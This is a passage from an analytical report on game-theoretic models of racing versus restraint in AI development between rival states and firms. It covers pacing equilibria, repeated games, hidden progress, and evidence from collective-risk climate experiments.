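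The assumption that waiting never lowers the risk is harder to reconcile with the rest of Tan's model, in which the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research. Doubling the research time raises that chance from 50 to 75 per cent. The pre-emption threshold leaves this out because it compares leading now with following now. Suppose a state could, by waiting, delay its rival's deployment long enough to double the research time. Its expected payoff as the follower would then be −2.5 if the disaster's harm, *D*, is 10 and −25 if *D* is 100. With *V* = 8, leading now is still worth −2 or −47, respectively. The state therefore does better to go first when *D* is 10 and to wait when *D* is 100, even though its rival is certain to deploy eventually.

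In all these cases, restraint is a state's best reply when the marginal risk multiplied by the loss from disaster exceeds the prize forgone. The marginal risk is how much the state's own decision to race raises the chance of disaster, given what its rival does. The prize forgone is what the state would gain by racing, leaving the disaster aside.

The table applies the rule to three models. For Tan's model, it uses *V* = 8. For the model by Abraham and colleagues, it uses the earlier example in which *T* is 1.6, with a 15 per cent risk. For the model by Roussel and colleagues, it assumes equal rivals, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. Each model has its own units, so the losses in the last column cannot be compared between models.

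| Model | Rival's choice | Marginal risk (percentage points) | Prize forgone | Restraint is better if the disaster costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Deploys | 0 | 3 | No amount is enough |
| Tan | Waits | 50 | 3 | 6 |
| Abraham and colleagues | Races | 0 | 1.6 | No amount is enough |
| Abraham and colleagues | Holds back | 15 | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| Roussel and colleagues | Races | 2.7 | 0.24 | 8.86 |
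| Roussel and colleagues | Pauses | 12.3 | 0.19 | 1.59 |

Tan gives the same advice as Abraham and colleagues to a state whose rival is racing. They disagree about deterrence only because Tan assumes that the rival is racing. Roussel and colleagues differ from both because, in their model, a state that pauses while its rival races might still win safely, which lowers the overall risk from 15 per cent to 12.3 per cent. The reduction is small, but a government that feared extinction might value it more than the prize.

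That reduction may be overstated. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state builds superintelligence, but they acknowledge that the loser might later build its own. If it did so carelessly, the winner's precautions would achieve less.

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, each team cuts precautions until a slightly better chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk. The result depends heavily on "enmity", the model's measure of how much a team would mind another team's success. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team would not mind at all, to 1, where it would consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

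If two teams know nothing about their own or each other's ability, and the largest possible lead in ability counts for as much as dropping every precaution, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when enmity is 1 and zero when it is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information can increase the danger. When teams with an enmity of 1 learn their own ability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

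### Whether winning would be decisive

Tan's assumption that the follower gets almost nothing comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to take control of all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that building AGI first would give a state such a lead. They imagine progress as numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the winner would need to be far ahead.

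Rivals have several ways to keep that lead short. They can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three, while only level five would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. A state about to be left behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Turning better AI into military dominance might also require manufacturing large numbers of weapons, which takes time.

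A likely objection is that AI could speed up its own development so much that a short lead would become a long one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

Rendall and colleagues report another reason for doubt from James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Governments' beliefs about a decisive advantage may therefore matter as much as whether one is possible.

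In Tan's model, these doubts amount to a larger share for the follower. But the suicide region disappears only when that share reaches about 45 per cent, so modest doubts do not remove the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs that support the same conclusion. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because winning may not be decisive.

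They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but a state with these payoffs still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Holding back would be the better reply to a rival that holds back only if racing alone were worth less than 3. It might well be, since they treat the numbers as rough and note that extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival.

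Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic and warn that a state that races on this assumption may cause the race it fears. In 2025 they saw little sign of a race to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought it was far from clear that China was trying to reach superintelligence first.

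*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that this makes racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could avoid an attack only if the rival did not understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the rival thought it could win. But a rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and a project of that size would be very hard to hide. A rival that expected to win would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time for precautions.

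The same assumption implies that losing control would be both more likely and worse. To overpower every other country and every other AI system, an AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they did learn to control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so democracy in the United States might not survive an American victory in the race.

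These arguments imply that the expected loss from racing is higher and that winning is worth less. They do not show that a state should hold back while its rival races, and Katzke and Futerman agree that it should not. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold is low partly because the payoffs make being left behind only slightly worse than a mutual race. A government that feared domination above all would rate being left behind much lower, so it would need more confidence in its rival's restraint before holding back.

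### When domination seems as bad as disaster

Game theory does not rule out a state fearing a rival's victory as much as a shared catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival, and compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, consider it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

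Tan's numbers understate this fear because they set *S* = 0, so a follower whose rival deploys safely gets the same payoff as if nobody had deployed. If domination instead cost the follower 10, as much as the disaster, and *V* stayed at 8, the follower's expected payoff would fall from −5 to −10, and the advantage of leading over following would grow from 3 to 8.

Waiting is still the best reply to a rival that waits (it yields 0, while racing yields −2), so the two states could benefit from an agreement. But each would have to be at least 67 per cent confident that the other would keep to it, up from 43 per cent. A government that fears domination as much as disaster can want an agreement, but it will need stronger evidence that its rival is complying.

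Katzke and Futerman give an example in which such a government would race. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, holding back doubles the chance of the worst case, so it goes ahead.

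The answer depends on how bad domination is compared with extinction. If China's project had the same 10 per cent chance of going out of control, the United States should hold back only if it considered domination less than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction. The answer also depends on the 20 per cent figure, which a treaty that China was likely to keep could lower. If the figure fell below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back even if it considered domination as bad as extinction.

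## Restraint that holds over time

Governments and AI developers reconsider from year to year whether to race or hold back, and each can respond to what its rivals have done. A state tempted to race therefore has to compare what it would gain before its rival reacts with what it would lose afterwards.

### Answering a breach with a race

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and that the rankings in the earlier table are amounts. Each state gets 3 a year if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 4. Both follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each holds back as long as the other does and races for ever after any breach. A state that breaks the arrangement gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year.

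Whether abandoning restraint is worthwhile depends on how much the state values later years. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Losing 1 in every later year then adds up to a loss of δ/(1 − δ) today. If δ is 0.9, the state would lose 9 to gain 1. The loss is at least as large as the gain whenever δ is at least one half, so mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, although the payoffs in any single year are still those of a prisoner's dilemma.

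The general result is the folk theorem. Each player has a payoff that it can secure even if the others do their worst. In an endlessly repeated game, any outcome that gives every player more than this on average can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In the example, a state can always secure 2 by racing. Mutual restraint gives each state more than that, so it can be an equilibrium.

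A threat deters only if the player who makes it would want to carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the theorem holds for two players even under this stricter requirement. Grim trigger meets the requirement here because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, but it is harsher than necessary. With δ at 0.9, two years of racing would lower the offender's payoff by 1.71, which is enough to deter a breach, so the states could then return to restraint. A shorter punishment is safer if governments sometimes make mistakes, since under grim trigger one false alarm starts a permanent race.

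The theorem has two well-known weaknesses. First, cooperation breaks down if both states know which year will be the last. Neither has any reason to hold back in the final year, so a threat about that year cannot deter a breach in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Second, the theorem shows only that lasting cooperation is possible, since racing every year is also an equilibrium, however patient the states are.

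### A rivalry that can end suddenly

Retaliation is possible only if the rivalry continues, and a decisive breakthrough or a disaster could end it. The chance of a sudden end reduces the value of future payoffs, just as impatience does. If a state would value a certain payoff next year at 90 per cent of the same payoff now, but sees a 50 per cent chance that the rivalry will end first, it values next year's payoff at only 45 per cent. That is below the threshold of one half, so grim trigger no longer sustains restraint.

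The probability of a disaster, unlike that of other endings, depends on what the players do. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, each player receives 2 for a round of unsafe development and 1 for a round of safe development, so no single round gives them a reason to hold back. They have a reason only over the whole race, as the risk of disaster builds up and threatens everything they have gained.

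Abraham and colleagues adapt their one-shot model to a race of this kind. In each round the two countries choose their pace, and with probability *p* nobody builds AGI and they play again. Otherwise AGI arrives, the countries receive the same payoffs as before, and the game is over. In the meantime they earn returns from ordinary AI: *h* per round for each country if both hold back, *m* if both race, and *a* for a country that races alone. (The letters here differ from those in the RAND study.) Under grim trigger, restraint holds if

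*c* + *p*(*h* − *m*)/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)*T* + *p*(*a* − *m*)

If pace makes no difference to the interim returns, this reduces to *c* > (1 − *p*)*T*. In the earlier example with *c* = 1 and *T* = 1.6, both countries raced. If they play repeatedly and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a breach yields 5.16 on average and restraint yields 6. A breach does better than restraint only if AGI arrives in the round in which the rival is unprepared. Otherwise, both countries end up racing and bear the shared loss. Restraint fails once the chance of AGI in a round exceeds 62.5 per cent.

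A distant AGI does not always help sustain restraint. Suppose racing raises each country's interim return by 0.05 a round, whether or not its rival races. Restraint still holds when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, but not when the chance is 1 per cent, because about 99 rounds of forgone returns then outweigh a loss of 1.

The model is probably too favourable to restraint in one respect. In the model, a country that races for a round and fails to build AGI keeps none of the progress it made, so its rival can restore equality by racing from the next round on. In reality, progress accumulates, so a country that cheats for a year may stay a year ahead.

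### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Later that month the economist Drew Fudenberg, who had helped to prove the 1986 version of the folk theorem, published a model of this idea with Andrew Koh. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two firms would pace themselves out of self-interest, with no government to make them. Progress accumulates in this model, and four things determine the result:

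- Capability. Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is a race, and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress.
- The safety threshold. This is the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1.
- The disaster hazard, λ. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard may grow as the leader moves further ahead of safety, but the follower's capability adds nothing to it.
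- Profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold, which carries no risk. A time unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With α = 2 and β = 1, that gain multiplies the firm's own profits by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. At a hazard of 0.5, each time unit spent above the threshold carries a 39 per cent chance of disaster.

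The results depend on how the hazard compares with the extra growth that racing brings. A racing firm gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than a pacing one. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's extra progress cancels part of its own. If one firm switches from pacing to racing while its rival's behaviour stays the same, the firm's profits grow faster by the full (1 − *g*)α. These two quantities are the cutoffs in the main theorem. When the hazard varies with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount.

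| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, which is deadlock. Between the cutoffs, both prefer pacing together but would race against a rival that always races, as in an assurance game. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead would rather slow down than keep racing, even if its rival never slows.

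No level of hazard produces a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees the other's progress immediately and can respond before a firm that speeds up has time to build a lead. The firms do not need to remember past breaches, since any breach shows up in their current capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also test grim trigger, in which both firms race forever after either departs from pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing under exactly the same condition.

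### Why a leader would let its rival catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The firm ahead may slow down or stop until the other draws level, and from then on both pace. Giving up the lead can make sense because the leader alone determines the risk. It can remove the danger by returning to the threshold, and the follower can catch up without creating new danger.

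Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, the discount rate *r* is 3, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the leader paces at speed 0.5 while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units. The leader's payoffs, per unit of its starting profits, are as follows.

| What the leader does | What happens after the rival catches up | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races for ever | The rival never catches up | 0.345 |
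| Paces | Both pace | 0.370 |
| Paces | Both race | 0.340 |

The leader slows down if it expects the rival to stop at parity; otherwise it races. Its willingness to slow down also depends on the size of its lead. At a constant hazard of 0.9 it would give up a lead of up to about 0.29, but at 0.6 no more than about 0.04, because a larger lead would take longer to surrender and the leader would lose more profit in the meantime. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold would give up a lead of any size.

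Whether restraint holds also depends on how far the firms have already gone beyond safety. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so pausing lowers the danger only once safety catches up. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms would wait if they were no more than about 0.06 units above the threshold. Beyond that distance they would race for ever, even though they would have paced if they had started on the threshold. An arrangement that would have worked earlier can therefore fail if the parties delay it.

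### Faster safety research and more patience

When *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. Firms developing a technology with a constant hazard of 0.45 could not sustain pacing before the rise, but afterwards pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the main one, which is that pacing firms give up less growth.

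However, faster safety progress does not always eliminate the race. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when *g* is arbitrarily close to the firms' top speed.

Patience helps for a different reason. A race grows more dangerous as it goes on, and a patient firm gives the later dangers more weight. If the hazard is the same at every distance above safety, this effect disappears and the cutoffs no longer depend on the discount rate.

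### When progress is hidden

AI companies usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a model and releasing it. During the lag, the unreleased model is invisible to rivals and creates neither profit nor risk. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore has *L* time units before its rival notices, and by then has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With *g* = 0.5, for example, a lag of 0.2 allows a lead of 0.1.

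Once the rival starts racing as well, the gap stays the same, so the cheat keeps its lead until disaster strikes. Pacing survives only if this is worth no more than pacing for ever. With *r* = 3, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard, the longest lag at which pacing survives is the solution to

(1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*))/(1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*)/(2 + λ) = 0.4

The first term is what the cheat earns while its rival still paces, and the second is what it earns once both race. The right side is the value of permanent pacing, 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), which is 1/2.5, or 0.4. With λ = 0.6, the equation becomes 0.476 − 0.0916e^(−2.1*L*) = 0.4, so e^(−2.1*L*) is 0.832 and *L* is 0.088. With λ = 0.9, e^(−2.4*L*) is 0.232 and *L* is 0.609.

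| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one time unit above safety | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Lead gained in secret by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 53% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 or more | 63% or more | Any | Any |

When the lags are longer than these, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 1.0 or higher, racing is not worth the danger even for a firm that nobody would ever catch.

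The model does not fix the length of a time unit. If a racing firm needed two years to gain one unit of capability, the lags for hazards of 0.6 and 0.9 would be about two months and fifteen months. But a discount rate of 3 means that a payoff one time unit away counts for only 5 per cent of an immediate one, so these firms would be very impatient. Lowering the discount rate *r* to 2 raises the two lags to 0.14 and 0.98 time units. Faster safety progress has a larger effect. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.6 from 0.09 to 0.28, and at 0.9 it makes pacing sustainable at any lag.

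Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

### When restraint is slow to show

A rival may also be slow to notice that a firm has stopped. A companion paper from July, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models this problem with firms that cannot restart once they stop. In the model, danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so it ends when the last firm stops. A firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival finds out and stops too.

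If the news travels too slowly, racing forever is an equilibrium. In one example, with a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 time units. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each knows that the other would rather stop than race on alone, and a firm that has stopped cannot resume, so the other has nothing to fear from it.

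That conclusion assumes that both firms are known to be rational. *Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that suspect their rival might never stop, whatever the danger. In the same example with an average delay of 2, racing for ever is the only equilibrium if each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9 per cent likely to be rational. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the firms might stop together at once or race for ever. Above 17 per cent, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium. These thresholds are low because the example assumes that disaster is very likely and the firms are patient.

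A modest improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement that depends on both sides stopping at the same moment, even though a larger improvement could help. If each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, the two can still agree to stop together when news takes longer than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average. When the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each does better to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and neither stops if both wait. Stopping first and relying on a quick response becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units.

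### From firms to states

Both papers model profit-maximising firms and suggest only that the results might extend to competition between the United States and China. A government would count deaths and social collapse as well as lost income, which would make pacing easier to sustain. It might also suffer more from its rival's progress, meaning a higher β. A higher β favours restraint in this model because it makes the threat of a renewed race a stronger deterrent. With β = 1.5 instead of 1, the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.6 rises from 0.09 to 0.22.

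This last result assumes that no lead, however large, lets one side disarm the other or stop it from responding, an assumption many governments would reject. It also assumes that profits change smoothly with capability and that only disaster can end the game. If a secret lead could become decisive, as in Tan's model, the side that cheated would not have to fear retaliation, and the longest safe lag would be shorter than the time needed to build such a lead.

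In the game, safety progress also raises the threshold at the same speed whether the players race or pause, and both can see exactly where it is. Real safety research depends on money, staff and access to advanced models, so a pause could speed it up or slow it down. Two governments could also disagree about how much capability is safe, and one might then treat as a breach what the other considers careful progress.

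The risk depends on the most capable developer, so a third country or company that raced past the threshold would endanger the two that were holding back. The reasoning in *Racing to Ruin* can extend to more firms if every firm sees immediately when another stops, which is hard to achieve.

Racing often remains an equilibrium even where pacing is possible. When progress is hidden, two firms that start level can be stuck in a race whatever the lag or the level of hazard, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. Patience, safety research and early detection make restraint easier to sustain once both sides expect it, but they do not create that expectation by themselves.

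## Experiments with groups facing a shared disaster

In many of the models so far, a race can persist even though both sides would prefer restraint. Experiments can show how often real people avoid this outcome. Since 2008, researchers have run dozens of experiments on groups whose members will all lose money unless together they pay enough to prevent the loss. Most are about climate change. Nobody in these games gains by coming first, so they measure only whether a common danger leads people to pay a cost that each would rather leave to others.

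### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the collective-risk dilemma, in 2008. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, they formed groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a fund for climate protection. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

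An equal share of the target was €20. The table shows how much money each player could expect to keep.

| Probability of loss if the target is missed | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

Only about half of the groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90 per cent, even though success was then worth five times as much as doing nothing. Groups that faced lower probabilities did worse, which is easy to explain because paying brought no gain on average at 50 per cent and left players worse off at 10 per cent.

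Doubts about the other players may explain some of this. Someone who paid €20 in a group that failed kept only €2 on average, compared with €4 for someone who paid nothing, so the game resembles an assurance game. But players could also hope that others would make up for what they didn't pay. Five people could raise the €120 by paying €24 each, and the sixth would then keep the full €40.

The cost of prevention matters too. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested 750 people online in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and could contribute some of them towards a group target. If the group missed its target, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining tokens. All 25 groups with a target of 100 tokens, half of the group's total, reached it. When the target was 150, only 64 per cent of groups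 did.

Each player in a successful group was left with 20 tokens in the easier version and 10 in the harder one, while a player who paid nothing in a group that failed kept 4. Suppose a player had to choose once between paying an equal share and paying nothing, and a single refusal would make the group fail. Paying would be the better choice if the player thought the chance that everyone else would pay was above 11 per cent in the easier version, or above 33 per cent in the harder one. The threatened loss was the same in both versions, but the harder one required more trust because each player's share was larger.

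### When nobody knows where the danger begins

All these groups knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how precisely groups knew the amount in an experiment with 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every contributed chip earned each member of the group €0.05. But if the total fell below a threshold, every player lost €15. The players announced non-binding pledges and then chose their contributions once.

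Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, and nine players contribute 135 between them. The tenth player does best to contribute the last 15, because this has a net cost of €5.25 and avoids a loss of €15. If the other nine contribute nothing, the tenth cannot reach 150 alone and does best to contribute nothing as well. This is an assurance game, in which the players only have to settle on the better of two equilibria.

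Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so a self-interested player will not contribute it. Yet it would bring the ten players a total benefit of €2, twice its price. The group would do best if all 200 chips were contributed, but each player does best to keep the expensive ones, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

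The narrower the range, the more each chip saves its buyer on average. If the range is *R* chips wide, an expensive chip saves an average of €15/*R*, which exceeds €0.95 only if *R* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was narrower than this and fail when it was wider. They tested five versions, all with an average threshold of 150.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the risk one expensive chip removes | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
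|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the chip that completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; one cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicted. The players in every version knew what a disaster would cost and had the means to prevent it. When the threshold was certain or nearly so, groups contributed close to the 150 or 155 chips needed for safety. In the widest range, most players gave either nothing or just their ten cheap chips.

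Uncertainty about the size of the loss was much less harmful. In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that it did not affect collective action. This makes sense for players who care only about the average loss, because a loss that is equally likely to be €10 or €20 deters them as much as a certain loss of €15. By the same logic, two governments could still hold back if they were unsure how bad a disaster would be, provided they knew what would trigger it.

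### Repeated decisions and early warnings

Experiments with a single decision may exaggerate the problem, because governments can watch each other and adjust. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round experiment with groups of six players, who each started with $40. Players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if their group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had, on average, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

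Free-riding was not the main reason for that gap. Groups in the uncertain version contributed $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group and far above the $11 that the theory predicts for self-interested players. Even contributing $107 would have left them more likely than not to suffer the loss, because the range was so wide.

Halfway through the game, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. A warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not help, and these groups had a 38 per cent chance of escaping the loss. Groups told that it lay between $108 and $132 had a 61 per cent chance, although with only ten groups in each version this improvement could be due to luck. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, which required just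 $2 a head more than an equal share of $120.

In their online experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues warned some groups halfway through that the threshold was around 150 tokens, rather than the 100 or so they had been preparing for. These groups raised their contributions sharply, but only 28 per cent reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36 per cent after a very precise one. Of the groups that had faced an uncertain threshold of around 150 from the start, 28 per cent reached it. A serious accident that revealed roughly where the danger began might likewise make states more careful, but not careful enough to avoid catastrophe.

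### Unequal players and non-binding pledges

Rival states seldom start with equal resources. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) adapted Milinski's game, with a 50 per cent chance of loss, to study inequality. A computer made everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In some groups, all six players paid €2 a round. In others, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, so they had either €28 or €40 left when they began making their own choices. In some groups, players could also announce twice during the game how much they intended to contribute.

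| Starting position | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, even the rise from two successes to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The players mostly kept their pledges, though nothing forced them to. After the second announcement, groups with unequal starting positions promised €32.60 on average for the last three rounds and paid €31.80.

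Unequal groups tended to succeed when their richer players gave generously early on. In the first round they controlled, the rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in successful groups had each paid about €20, while in failed groups the rich had paid €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Ninety per cent of the poor players agreed that the rich should pay more, but only 62 per cent of the rich did.

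This gives some support to the idea that the state in front should make the first concession, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. However, groups with generous rich players may have contained more cooperative people, so the result is not proof. The rich players also risked only money by going first, whereas a leading state would give up part of its lead.

Communication seems to work mainly on people who are already willing to cooperate. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects did better. Cooperative players kept contributing even when their group had fallen behind, but committed free-riders did not change their behaviour. In a group of six, the others can sometimes make up for a free-rider, but if one of two rival states keeps racing, the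 other may be unable to compensate.

### How rival states differ from the players

Most of the evidence comes from students playing for small sums. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 sources and found that 92 of the studies used only students, while 21 recruited people from relevant groups such as policymakers or workers in industries affected by climate change. They also note that players usually cooperate by giving money, whereas protecting the climate often means giving up something profitable. Restraint in a race requires the same kind of sacrifice. Most games also begin with strangers, whereas two governments bring decades of disputes and agreements with them.

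The games also offer no prize for coming first, which probably matters more. A player who refuses to pay keeps a few euros but gains no power over the others. The games therefore leave out most of the temptation gain, *T*, and their success rates are probably higher than rival states would achieve. The idealised AI race experiment discussed earlier gave players a rival to overtake, and those who fell behind developed AI less safely.

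In some ways, two states are better placed to cooperate than the players in these experiments. A government that expects a catastrophe stands to lose far more than €40, and two parties can follow each other's behaviour more easily than ten can. Each state also bears a larger share of the harm it causes. If a disaster hurts everyone equally, one of two states suffers half the total damage, while a player in a group of ten suffers a tenth. A group of ten can therefore fail to cooperate where two players would succeed.

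*Loss avoidance during social interactions* comes closer to a contest between two states, because its participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In some of the games, players could lose real money. Across three experiments, with 24, 46 and 44 participants, the prospect of avoiding losses had only a weak effect on cooperation. But these losses depended on the players' choices in each round, and no shared disaster could end the game, so the result is weak evidence of how two players would respond to a catastrophe.

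### An unknown danger point between two states

Threshold uncertainty can undermine restraint between two players as well. Suppose each further step in developing a dangerous technology is worth 1.5 to the state that takes it, and a disaster would cost each state 100. Both governments know that the disaster will strike somewhere in the next 100 steps, but every step is equally likely to be the one that triggers it. (These numbers are invented.)

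One more step adds one percentage point to the risk, which is an expected loss of 1 for each state. The state that takes the step gains 1.5 and loses 1, so it goes ahead. If both do this, each gains 1.5 and loses 2. Both governments accept that the danger is real and would be better off if both stopped, but each has a reason to continue.

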